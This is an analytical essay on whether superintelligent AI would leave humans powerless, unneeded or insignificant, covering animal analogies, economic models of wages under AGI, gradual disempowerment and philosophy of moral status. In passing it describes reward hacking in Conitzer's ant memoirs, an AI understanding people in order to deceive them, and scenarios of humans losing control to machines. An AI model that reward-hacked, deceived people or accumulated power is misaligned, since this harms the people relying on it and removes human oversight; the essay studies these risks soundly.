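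A huge difference in intelligence does not by itself determine which animals die out. Ants breed quickly, can live under a pavement and are rarely worth exterminating, whereas sea cows bred slowly and were valuable as meat. This is only modest comfort for people, because we resemble sea cows in some of the relevant ways. We are large and slow to reproduce, and our farms and cities take up land and energy that a machine might use for something else.

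### Gorillas, chickens and a baby

The AI researcher Stuart Russell compared humanity with gorillas in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In his account of the "gorilla problem", quoted in the review *Human Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago. Russell asks, "How do gorillas feel about this?" Humans were physically weaker than gorillas but more intelligent, and they came to dominate the world and push gorillas to its margins (Taipei Times, 2024).

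Most people have nothing against gorillas, and many are fond of them, but their survival now depends on human decisions about logging, hunting and conservation. Mountain gorillas have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand, largely because people decided to protect them. Their recovery illustrates their powerlessness as much as their decline did, because humans made the important decisions in both cases.

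The gorilla comparison supports the link between intelligence and power better than the others do, because humans came to dominate gorillas despite being weaker. But it is only one case, and an unarmed person alone in a forest does not dominate a gorilla. Humans became powerful by cooperating in large numbers and passing on knowledge over thousands of generations, so individual intelligence explains only part of their dominance. This may not be reassuring, because copies of an AI could cooperate and share knowledge more easily than people can.

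Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in a podcast interview that anyone who wants to know what life is like "when you're not the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken" (transcript on Metacast's *Godfather of AI*). The Singju Post (2025) dates the interview to 16 June.

The chicken in Hinton's quip is a useful counterexample to Butler's view that machines would be kind to people because they needed them. People rely on the world's more than 20 billion chickens for meat and eggs, but the chickens have no power over how they are treated, and farmers often keep them in miserable conditions.

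Later in 2025 Hinton proposed a more hopeful comparison, a mother and her baby. It is the only one of these comparisons in which the weaker side regularly gets its way. The mother is far more intelligent, but the baby has a good deal of control over what she does because she cares about it. Hinton suggested that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct.

But evolution gave mothers their instincts, and engineers would have to find a way to give machines the equivalent. The baby's influence is also narrow. It can get fed at three in the morning by crying, but it does not choose where the family lives. Most babies eventually grow up and make their own decisions, while humanity might stay dependent permanently. Sparrow would presumably say that a baby is dominated too. Under Hinton's model, people could survive and live well beside a superintelligence, but they would not be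 in charge.

### Why people do not trade with ants

People who hope that a superintelligence would find it worthwhile to trade with humanity often hear the reply that "we don't trade with ants". The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thought this reply misunderstood why we don't. She disputed the usual explanation, that ants have nothing to offer and that people could take anything they did have. She argued that ants could do plenty of valuable work that people could not take by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, mending small cracks, looking for smoke inside walls, and driving other insects away from crops.

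Grace estimated what it would cost to hire ants to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food, which costs about $3 as sugar. She raised the figure to $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging for themselves. She supposed that a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, or about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than 50 grams, so the colony could clean it for about $5 a day. A human cleaner in the United States charged around $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, and sweeping is one of the jobs at which ants have the least advantage over people.

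According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't explain a deal to them. Ants may also lack the concepts to understand a deal and the memory to keep a promise. Even a little communication would let both sides benefit. For example, if people could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving, the ants would get food and people would avoid the effort of killing them. AI systems can already talk to people, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would not exist between people and machines.

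Grace argued that even if a superintelligence had thoughts far beyond our vocabulary, that would not rule out trade, because trade does not require a shared understanding of everything. The offer "go over there and we won't kill you", for example, uses no difficult concepts. But that offer is closer to a threat than a wage. Ants that accepted it would survive, but they would still have to leave the kitchen. Grace's argument gives a reason to think extermination is less likely, but it does not show that the weaker side would have any more power.

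The strongest reply is that people might have nothing to sell that a machine would need. Ants can do things that humans can't because they are small, but a machine that could build robots of any size might have no such gap in its abilities. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine could nearly always find a more efficient way to get something done than using humans, and that it probably would not care about people even slightly. If both claims are true, a machine might replace its trading partners and use their land and energy for something else. The economic principle of comparative advantage explains why it can be worth trading with someone who is worse at everything, but it assumes that the weaker party stays alive and keeps its property.

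Grace had already conceded that AI would probably do everything people do at some point, and that we would then be less useful to it than ants could be to us if they could talk. She added that machines might become very powerful before they reached that point, which would leave people with niche uses for a while. Her argument shows that ants are a poor example of a useless creature, but not that people would always have something to sell.

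### Could ants tell people what to do?

Giving orders to a far more intelligent being may require many more shared ideas than trade, which needs only a few. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans, making them do what ants want according to the ants' own concepts, rather than look after ants as humans think best. He assumes that the alignment works as designed, and uses a series of imaginary memoirs by ant-aligned humans to test whether the ants would have much reason to be pleased.

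In the first memoir, humans build bridges for ant colonies and throw spears at anteaters. They enjoy the work, do nothing else and never develop a theory of infectious disease. When ants begin dying in large numbers, the humans don't know how to help, and they carry on with their tasks. The ants have wasted most of what humans can do by asking only for things that ants can understand.

In the second memoir, humans are given more freedom and a strong sense of satisfaction from killing anteaters. They respond by covering much of the land with anteater farms. They drop the animals right beside the colonies to spear them, and sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first. AI researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. People could have predicted the usual examples with more thought, but the ants could not have predicted this one, or understood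 an explanation afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

In the fourth memoir, humans may study whatever they like but can only advise the ants, which might seem safer than letting them intervene. They learn to tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a deadly fungus arrives.

By the seventh memoir, humans are trying to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that understood relativity would have to be very different from real ants. If the Council instead just maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be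 acting on its own idea of what is good for them.

Conitzer concludes that many approaches to alignment look inadequate for a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He suspects that many talented researchers are not really imagining so large a gap, and he does not accuse them of wasting their time. They may expect a machine that understands each subject about as well as a very gifted person could after a lifetime of study, so that people could still contribute to decisions with enough help. Or they may worry about a machine that is vastly better than people at a few things, such as engineering organisms, and worse at others. Conitzer considers the second possibility more realistic and doubts the first, because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the upper limit of intelligence.

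Some of the memoirs apply to people better than others. The fourth and seventh depend on the ants' inability to follow an explanation or answer a question. Someone who could never design an antibiotic can still understand that a pill will kill the bacteria making them ill, and can refuse to take it. How much this helps depends on whether a machine's plans have short, honest explanations, and long machine proofs raise the same difficulty. The anteater farms are harder to dismiss because they require only that the system has one harmful option nobody thought to forbid, which could happen with a far smaller gap than the one between people and ants.

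### What the ants never had

Ants did not design humans, but people choose what to train AI systems on, test them, and can decide not to release them. Conitzer admits that this breaks the analogy, but sets it aside because he is interested in what an aligned future would look like, not how it might come about. The difference matters a lot for predicting what machines will do, because it gives people a chance to shape the machines' goals, although building a machine does not guarantee control over it.

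Humanity can still decide whether to build a superintelligence, whereas the ancestors we share with gorillas had no say in whether humans evolved. Vinge thought competition would make this decision meaningless, but the signatories of the 2025 statement against superintelligence evidently thought it was worth trying to influence it. Animal comparisons cannot help here, because no animal has faced the decision.

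AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, while people did not learn to think from ants. A machine might therefore understand people far better than people understand insects, even if, as Hofstadter feared, it became as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. That understanding should make the machine easier to instruct. But it could understand people without caring about them, as a successful con artist does.

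The ability to talk has a similar drawback. People's one effective way of communicating with ants is to leave out poisoned bait, which the workers carry home and share with the colony. A machine fluent in human languages could make people much better offers than ants ever get, but it could also deceive them much more thoroughly.

### Which kind of obsolescence?

| Comparison | Position of the weaker side | Sense of "obsolete" it supports |
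|---|---|---|
| Butler's horse and dog (1863) | Useful servants | Powerless, but still needed |
| Minsky's pets (1970) and Shannon's dogs (1987) | Companions who depend on their owner's favour | Powerless |
| Hawking's anthill (2015) and Yudkowsky's skyscraper (2025) | Obstacles | Powerless; unneeded only if people have nothing to offer |
| Russell's gorillas (2019) | A species whose future others decide | Powerless |
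| Hinton's chicken (2025) | Livestock | Powerless, but still needed |
| Hinton's mother and baby (2025) | Dependants whose carer responds to them | None directly; a way to keep some influence |

The comparisons most strongly support the prediction that people would be powerless. Horses, pets, gorillas and chickens live in very different conditions, but people make the big decisions about all of them. The comparisons suggest that a large advantage in intelligence can give one side power over another, and that neither usefulness nor affection gives the weaker side a say. They cannot show how likely machines are to gain such power over people, who build them and may be able to design them differently.

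The comparisons offer little support for the claim that people would be unneeded. Two involve animals that people need very much, and Grace's argument suggests that ants would be worth employing if they could take instructions. The comparisons also don't show that machines will surpass people, since that is a premise of each one.

The comparisons give the least support to the claim that people would be unimportant, though that claim is probably what makes the ant comparison upsetting. The engineer's indifference to the anthill doesn't determine how much it matters, just as a gorilla's life didn't become worth less when humans evolved.

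## Would people still be needed, and would they keep any power?

An economy can employ people who are worse than machines at everything. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes every product with less labour, because each can concentrate on the work in which its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. Writers who expect people to keep their jobs often apply this principle, called comparative advantage, to people and machines. The principle is sound, but it only determines who should do which work, not how much anyone earns.

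### Comparative advantage and the five-cent wage

Suppose that in an hour a computer can write 20 reports or translate 1,000 pages, while a person can write one report or translate ten pages. The computer is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to write one report, the computer could translate 50 pages and the person only ten, so the person has a comparative advantage in reports. If the person writes a report and swaps it for 30 translated pages, they get three times as many pages as they could have translated themselves. The computer's owner gets the report for 30 pages instead of 50. Both sides gain, and they could still gain if the computer were a million times faster at both jobs.

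Now suppose that anyone can rent the computer for $1 an hour. The twenty reports it writes in that hour then cost 5 cents each. No firm would pay a person more than that for a report of the same quality, so someone who writes one report an hour can earn at most 5 cents an hour. That is more than the one cent they could earn by translating, but not enough to live on.

If demand for computing power exceeded supply and the rent rose to $400 an hour, each computer-written report would cost $20, and the most a person could earn would also rise to $20 an hour. Their wage could rise without them getting any better at writing reports because it depends on the price of the alternative. But $20 an hour would buy a decent living only if data centres had not also driven up the price of electricity, land and food.

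In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that the role of human workers in production would shrink and then disappear, as the role of farm horses did once farmers had tractors. Horses never lost their comparative advantage, since there was always some job at which they were less bad than at others. But when a horse's work became worth less than its food and stabling, farmers stopped breeding replacements. Europe now has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890.

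Horses, however, were useful mainly for their muscle power, whereas people who lose one kind of work have usually found another. The descendants of farm labourers became clerks, nurses and programmers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) explain why this might stop. They argue that new jobs are new combinations of very small tasks that already existed. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what result is needed, drafts some text, reads the output and judges whether to try again. People did all of this long before the job existed. If machines could do every small task, they could do a new job as soon as someone invented it.

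### When would wages collapse?

Korinek and Suh use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do every task people can. In their model, people can do all tasks, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. The tasks depend on one another, as in a restaurant, where ten cooks with no waiters can serve few meals. As long as machinery is plentiful and some tasks still require people, the supply of human labour limits output, and wages are high.

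Wages in this model can collapse well before machines can do everything. The simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour, and machines can do 61% of tasks. That much machinery could cover about 82% of tasks. If machines became able to do more than 82% and nobody built any more of them, the remaining human-only tasks would no longer occupy everyone. Some people would have to do the same tasks as machines, and competition would push all wages down to what a unit of machinery earns. With the parameters that Korinek and Suh chose, this is about 64% below the starting wage. Building more machinery makes labour scarce again, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. They simulated four versions of this race:

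| Scenario | Assumption about automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, forever | Rise indefinitely, while output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of difficult ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

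The long-run results depend mainly on whether human work has a maximum complexity. The AGI scenarios assume that it does, because the brain's computing capacity is limited. In those scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years, while wages stay flat.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also requires something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and a tenth of income goes to its owners, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if machines also automate research, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages even after they collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects and do not estimate which would be larger.

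The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about people's wages but not about their usefulness. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work for some finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy could keep growing without more supplementary work, but growth would eventually stall without more bottleneck work.

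Restrepo concludes that machines would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people might work alongside them. If only people did one of these jobs, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy. Using machines for that job too would then be worthwhile, so comparative advantage wouldn't reserve any bottleneck work for people alone.

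Each person's work would then be worth the computing power it saved, as in the example of the reports. Wages would stay above zero but stop rising with output, and labour's share of national income would fall towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54 a second. Even at the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10^26 of that total.

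Restrepo also proves, within his model, that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers withdrew to a zone without AI, they could produce as much as they used to, so a competitive economy would have to pay them at least that much to stay. The proof assumes that production requires only labour and computing power. Real workers who withdrew would also need land, energy and buildings, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that people also own land and other resources, so their combined income from wages and resources would still rise. That gain might not reach people who own nothing but their labour. Total wages could also rise while many individual workers lost most of their income.

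Much of the disagreement about wages comes from different starting points. Korinek and Suh begin with workers who already earn more because they have machinery to work with, and full automation removes that extra pay. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no computing power at all, so workers have no such extra pay to lose. All three predict that people would stop being essential. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

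### How much skilled work can AI already do?

These results mostly describe an economy in which AI can do everything, and no such AI is publicly known. AI research is one of the best-documented cases of AI taking over skilled work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that when tasks would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

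Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement could be due to its researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The researchers interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from the development of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would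 last.

Anthropic used a slightly different measure, the share of its AI research and development in which Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

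OpenAI's researchers are still needed, since agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks and people must choose the tasks and check the results. For now, automation may even make the researchers more valuable, as it does for workers in the early stages of Korinek and Suh's model. But the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so their failures may not keep researchers needed for a whole career.

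### What could keep people in paid work?

Computing power is still expensive. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. According to The Rundown AI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. That works out to about $53 an hour, though the estimate is rough because it mixes a median with an average. If an agent worked at a human pace, a person could earn a good wage, up to about $53 an hour, without costing more than the agent. If the agent worked ten times as fast, that limit would fall to about $5 an hour.

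High prices for computing power also encourage investors to build more chip factories and data centres. Korinek and Suh found that a burst of automation can make computing power extremely profitable, but only until investors have built enough of it. Wages fall while computers take over the newly automated tasks, then rise again if there are enough other tasks that only people can do. Scarce computing power could therefore protect workers for some time, but probably not permanently.

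Another reason to employ people is that some customers want a human. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society could automate but prefers to leave to people, such as that of priests and judges. Enough of these jobs could keep wages rising even after full automation became possible, and they might need only a fairly small share of spending in a rich economy. For example, if output grew tenfold and people spent a tenth of it on human services, those services would earn as much as the entire economy produces today.

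Restrepo doubts that people would insist on human service if machines were much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it lacked "the human touch". He is probably right about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. His argument is much weaker for football matches and wedding singers, where customers may be paying partly to see a person perform. Some jobs, such as judging, fall in between. Korinek and Suh note that if machines became demonstrably fairer than human judges, leaving cases to people might become hard to defend.

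Governments could also slow automation by law. In one simulation, a planner begins slowing automation in year 14 of the twenty-year AGI scenario, choosing the pace that is best for wages. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. One country would find it difficult to keep this up while its rivals grew richer. A minimum wage would not help by itself, since a firm that can buy a report for 5 cents has no reason to hire someone at $15 an hour.

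Unlike the horses that engines replaced, people can own capital, which would protect them from poverty even if nobody needed their work. A family with a large enough stake in the data centres could live well without wages, though they might not find a life without paid work satisfying. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land and sharing out the returns. But dividends and universal incomes last only as long as governments and courts uphold them, so people who depended on them would have good reason to want to keep political power.

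### How people could lose power gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could become powerless without an AI rebellion or a sudden leap in technology. Governments and companies serve people partly because people make them do so, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also serve people because they need them. Companies cannot operate without workers and customers, and governments cannot operate without taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

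Kulveit and colleagues argue that people easily overlook how much this dependence matters because no society has ever existed without it. If AI replaced people in most roles, the dependence would end. Deliberate control would also weaken, because a strike has no force if the employer does not need the strikers. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and governments that kept people in charge of every decision would fall behind those that did not. Even leaders who disliked the trend would feel pressure to follow it.

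**The economy.** Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers' share of national income has stayed close to 60% for more than a century. People can buy coffee in any city because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money and customers have earned some to spend. If wages disappeared, businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to speed up the change. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but face few equivalent costs for AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so employers would have fewer skilled people to hire and would need machines more. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy, and some people cannot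 afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

However, people own companies, and an economy without workers might simply serve those owners. That would be bad for everyone else but would not make humanity as a whole powerless. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI might work too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to supervise, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. This is possible, but shareholders can already dismiss managers whose work they barely understand. Power seems at least as likely to pass to a small group of owners as to machines.

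Culture has always needed living people to pass on its ideas, customs and stories. A belief that killed all its followers would die out with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and read could remove that limit. People might also spend more time with AI companions, which can offer patience and affection that other people often can't.

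Sydney, an emotionally volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is an early example of culture spreading through machines. Users posted its outbursts online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. Companies now usually modify their models to prevent its return, which shows that people can still suppress a machine persona they dislike.

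The paper compares the milder cultural outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and can reach more people than before, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture might similarly flourish but have little influence in a world where machines make most of the culture.

Governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Where that need is weaker, rulers have less reason to listen to the public. Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries that live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite while largely ignoring everyone else. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue.

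Rulers of oil states still need human police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they began. Elections could continue, but politicians might depend on AI to propose, draft and interpret laws that voters could no longer understand.

Norway complicates the comparison with oil states. It has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive large oil revenues. But Norway also taxes its citizens heavily and needs them as workers and officials, so its experience does not show what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

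### Would people notice and stop it?

A government could try to keep AI companies in check by taxing them and giving everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Their warning applies directly to the universal income that Restrepo suggests, and less strongly to shares that people own themselves, although a government could confiscate those too.

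Voters might also notice what was happening and demand change. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But tobacco companies eventually lost many of those battles, and smoking fell sharply in many rich countries, so the example supports only the narrower claim that companies can delay action for a very long time. Such a delay would be more dangerous with AI, because people might be losing their ability to act in the meantime.

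The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in two gradual scenarios, one from Kulveit and colleagues and one from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It identifies a common assumption in such accounts, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. A war, a financial crash or a serious accident could break that trend and give people a chance to reverse course. However, the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues requires only steady improvement in AI, a weaker assumption than the sudden leap in many takeover stories. A crisis could also increase reliance on AI if governments turned to it for help.

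AI itself might help people keep their influence. If everyone had a loyal and competent AI adviser, voters could find out how a thousand-page bill would affect them, and small shareholders could monitor managers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that obedient machines would be enough, because society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every system followed its instructions. Advisers would make that drift easier to see, but they would not restore the bargaining power people lose when they are no longer needed.

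The case for gradual disempowerment is a strong account of how incentives could lead people to lose power even if AI systems did exactly what they were told. It is weaker as a forecast because it does not establish that the loss would be permanent, which depends on whether people act while governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the process, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much popular culture people still create. But they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

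### Is the outcome a choice?

Competition drives much of this process, so an agreement among the competitors could slow it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

A voluntary slowdown would be hard to sustain, because a company that kept going could win customers from those that held back. Mandatory rules would remove that incentive only if they covered enough companies and countries that nobody gained much by staying out. If the rules depended on what a system can do, regulators would also need reliable tests. The measurement problems that Kinniment and colleagues describe would make those tests harder to design.

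Even a lasting ban on superintelligence would not by itself keep people employed. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse when machines match people, or even earlier. Gradual disempowerment requires only that machines be good and cheap enough to replace people. A slowdown or a ban would mainly give people more time to understand and correct their machines. To protect people's incomes and political influence, governments would also have to decide who owns the computing power and which jobs to reserve for people, such as judge, police officer and soldier. They could do so without waiting for companies to agree to slow down.

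## Would being surpassed make human life matter less?

Even if governments protected people's incomes and political influence, machines could still do almost everything better than people, and many people feel that this alone would make human life matter less. Astronomy has long provoked a similar feeling. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal wrote that the silence of infinite space frightened him, and philosophers still argue about whether the size of the universe is any reason to feel small. Much of their reasoning also applies to machines.

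### Intrinsic worth and share of the total

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), the philosopher Guy Kahane distinguishes a thing's value from its significance. Intrinsic value depends only on the thing itself. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it is just as bad in an infinite universe as in a tiny one. Significance is how much attention and concern something deserves, so it also depends on what else of value exists. A stain on your suit may deserve some attention on an ordinary morning but none at the scene of a terrible accident.

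Kahane concludes that empty space cannot make people insignificant, because nothing in it competes with them for concern. He argues that life on Earth is immensely significant if it is the only life anywhere, but that human significance is "massively diluted" if the universe contains many other civilisations. Kahane was writing about aliens, but machines with good lives of their own would have the same effect.

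Suppose that all human lives together contain 100 units of good, and that machines gradually come to have good lives too:

| Good in human lives | Good in machine lives | Human share of the total | Loss if human lives ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 900 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 100 |

By the last row the human share has fallen to 1%, but nobody's life is any worse, and the end of humanity would destroy as much good as before.

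Whether a machine matters for its own sake depends on more than its ability. A system that proves theorems but has no experiences or interests has no life that could go well or badly, so on most views its existence would have no value in itself, however brilliant it was. Such systems could therefore surpass people at everything while human lives remained the only ones that matter. Anyone who argues that being less capable would make people less significant has to show that machines matter for their own sake, which cannot be established by testing their intelligence.

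Philosophers also disagree about whether a shrinking share is bad in any way. Lovett and Riedener (2019), in *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, imagine that you give $100 to feed Joanna, a victim of famine, and then learn that millions of others are starving. Your gift now seems less important, though it helped Joanna just as much. They explore a view that would justify this reaction, Proportionalism, on which something's importance is how much it matters in itself divided by how much everything in the universe matters. On the rival view, Intrinsicism, importance is simply how much something matters in itself, so your gift is as important as it was before.

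Even Proportionalism gives people no reason to neglect one another. If machine lives made every human concern a hundredth as important, feeding Joanna would still be more important than paying for priority boarding, by the same ratio. But the most that anyone could appropriately care about either would fall. In its simplest form, the view implies that parents should care less about their children if machines are flourishing somewhere else. Lovett and Riedener also accept that a headache in a universe where nothing else happened would be more important than a murder in ours. These implications are good reasons to prefer Intrinsicism.

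Individuals would notice little difference. Each person is already one of about eight billion, and Kahane adapts Sartre's line about hell to say that "insignificance is other people". Most of us cope with this, partly because importance depends on the setting. Kahane's *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* gives the example of a slip of the tongue that offends a client, which might be very important to someone's career but completely unimportant in the history of their country. In the same way, a grandmother does not become less important to her family because machines thrive in a distant data centre, though she might if the grandchildren came to prefer an AI companion.

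However, humanity as a whole could lose some value. Kahane thinks intelligent life has extra value if it is rare, just as a fragment of an ancient statue is more precious if few others like it survive. Human intelligence would lose some of this extra value if machines became intelligent and conscious too.

### Importance without influence

People who lost their influence over the world might conclude that they no longer mattered. The philosophers Nick Hughes and David Benatar similarly argue that humans don't matter on a cosmic scale, because human actions have almost no effect beyond the Earth.

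Kahane replies by imagining a device that lets people change the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. It would give them enormous influence, but nothing would get better or worse, so he thinks it wouldn't make them more important. He also argues that something can be important without influence. For example, Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his manuscripts. If Brod had obeyed, Kafka would still have written landmarks of European literature, and on Kahane's view he would be an important writer even though nobody had read him.

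For Kahane, something's importance depends on how much difference it makes to the total amount of value, either by causing good or bad things or by having value itself, so powerless people could still be important. But he adds that if the universe is full of intelligent life, humanity may be important only if it has far-reaching influence. In the last row of the table, people account for so little of the total value that they would matter on the largest scale mainly through what they did for the machines, and they could do very little if they had also lost their power.

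But if machines with good lives would never have existed without humans, then human history is responsible for all 10,000 units. The generation that created the machines might therefore be among the most important that ever lived, while its great-grandchildren might be among the least important.

### Could a machine count for more than a person?

The discussion so far rests on the assumption that a benefit matters equally whoever receives it. But a more capable mind might have a higher moral status, and its interests would then outweigh similar human interests. Philosophers have mostly debated this possibility in the case of people who enhance their own minds with technology. They call beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people "post-persons".

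Allen Buchanan doubts that post-persons are possible. On the account he favours, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable. This ability works as a threshold, like the voting age. Just as a sixty-year-old gets no more votes than a twenty-year-old, a being that reasons brilliantly has no higher status than one that reasons adequately.

Agar (2012) replies in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that there may be another, higher threshold for moral status. A language school might put students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but still move the best ones to the advanced class. Similarly, the differences between human minds might be too small to affect moral status, while a much larger difference would.

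Nobody can say what the higher moral status would depend on. Agar thinks we should expect this, because anyone who fully understood the superior kind of reasoning could do it, just as someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. He argues for the higher status by induction. Rocks have no moral claims, sheep have some and people have more, and mental abilities could improve far beyond the human range, so he thinks a fourth level is likely.

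Three examples are not much evidence, as Agar partly concedes. Each step from rocks to sheep to people also adds a new ability. Sheep can suffer, unlike rocks, and people can give reasons for their actions. Someone who is only better at giving reasons does not obviously have a new ability.

Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons because they might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people. Most people think it is permissible to sacrifice a person only in a "supreme emergency", such as to prevent a nuclear disaster. But they accept experiments on monkeys to find better treatments for human diseases. Agar calls such cases "supreme opportunities", and fears that post-persons could justifiably use people in the same way. He doubts that people would get much in return, since no doctor would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for a Parkinson's treatment, even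 if monkeys had suffered to make the treatment possible.

In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Douglas is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. A post-person who cured most cancers, for example, might leave ordinary people better off even if they lost some moral protection. Agar's analogy also assumes that the experiments on monkeys are justified. If they are wrong, they provide no reason to think that superior beings could rightly experiment on us.

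Machines could have stronger claims to resources than people even without a higher moral status. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They suppose that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Giving that energy to the machines would then support 120 times as much life.

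Digital minds might also be happier. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal can add nearly as many. Engineers could design digital minds without this imbalance.

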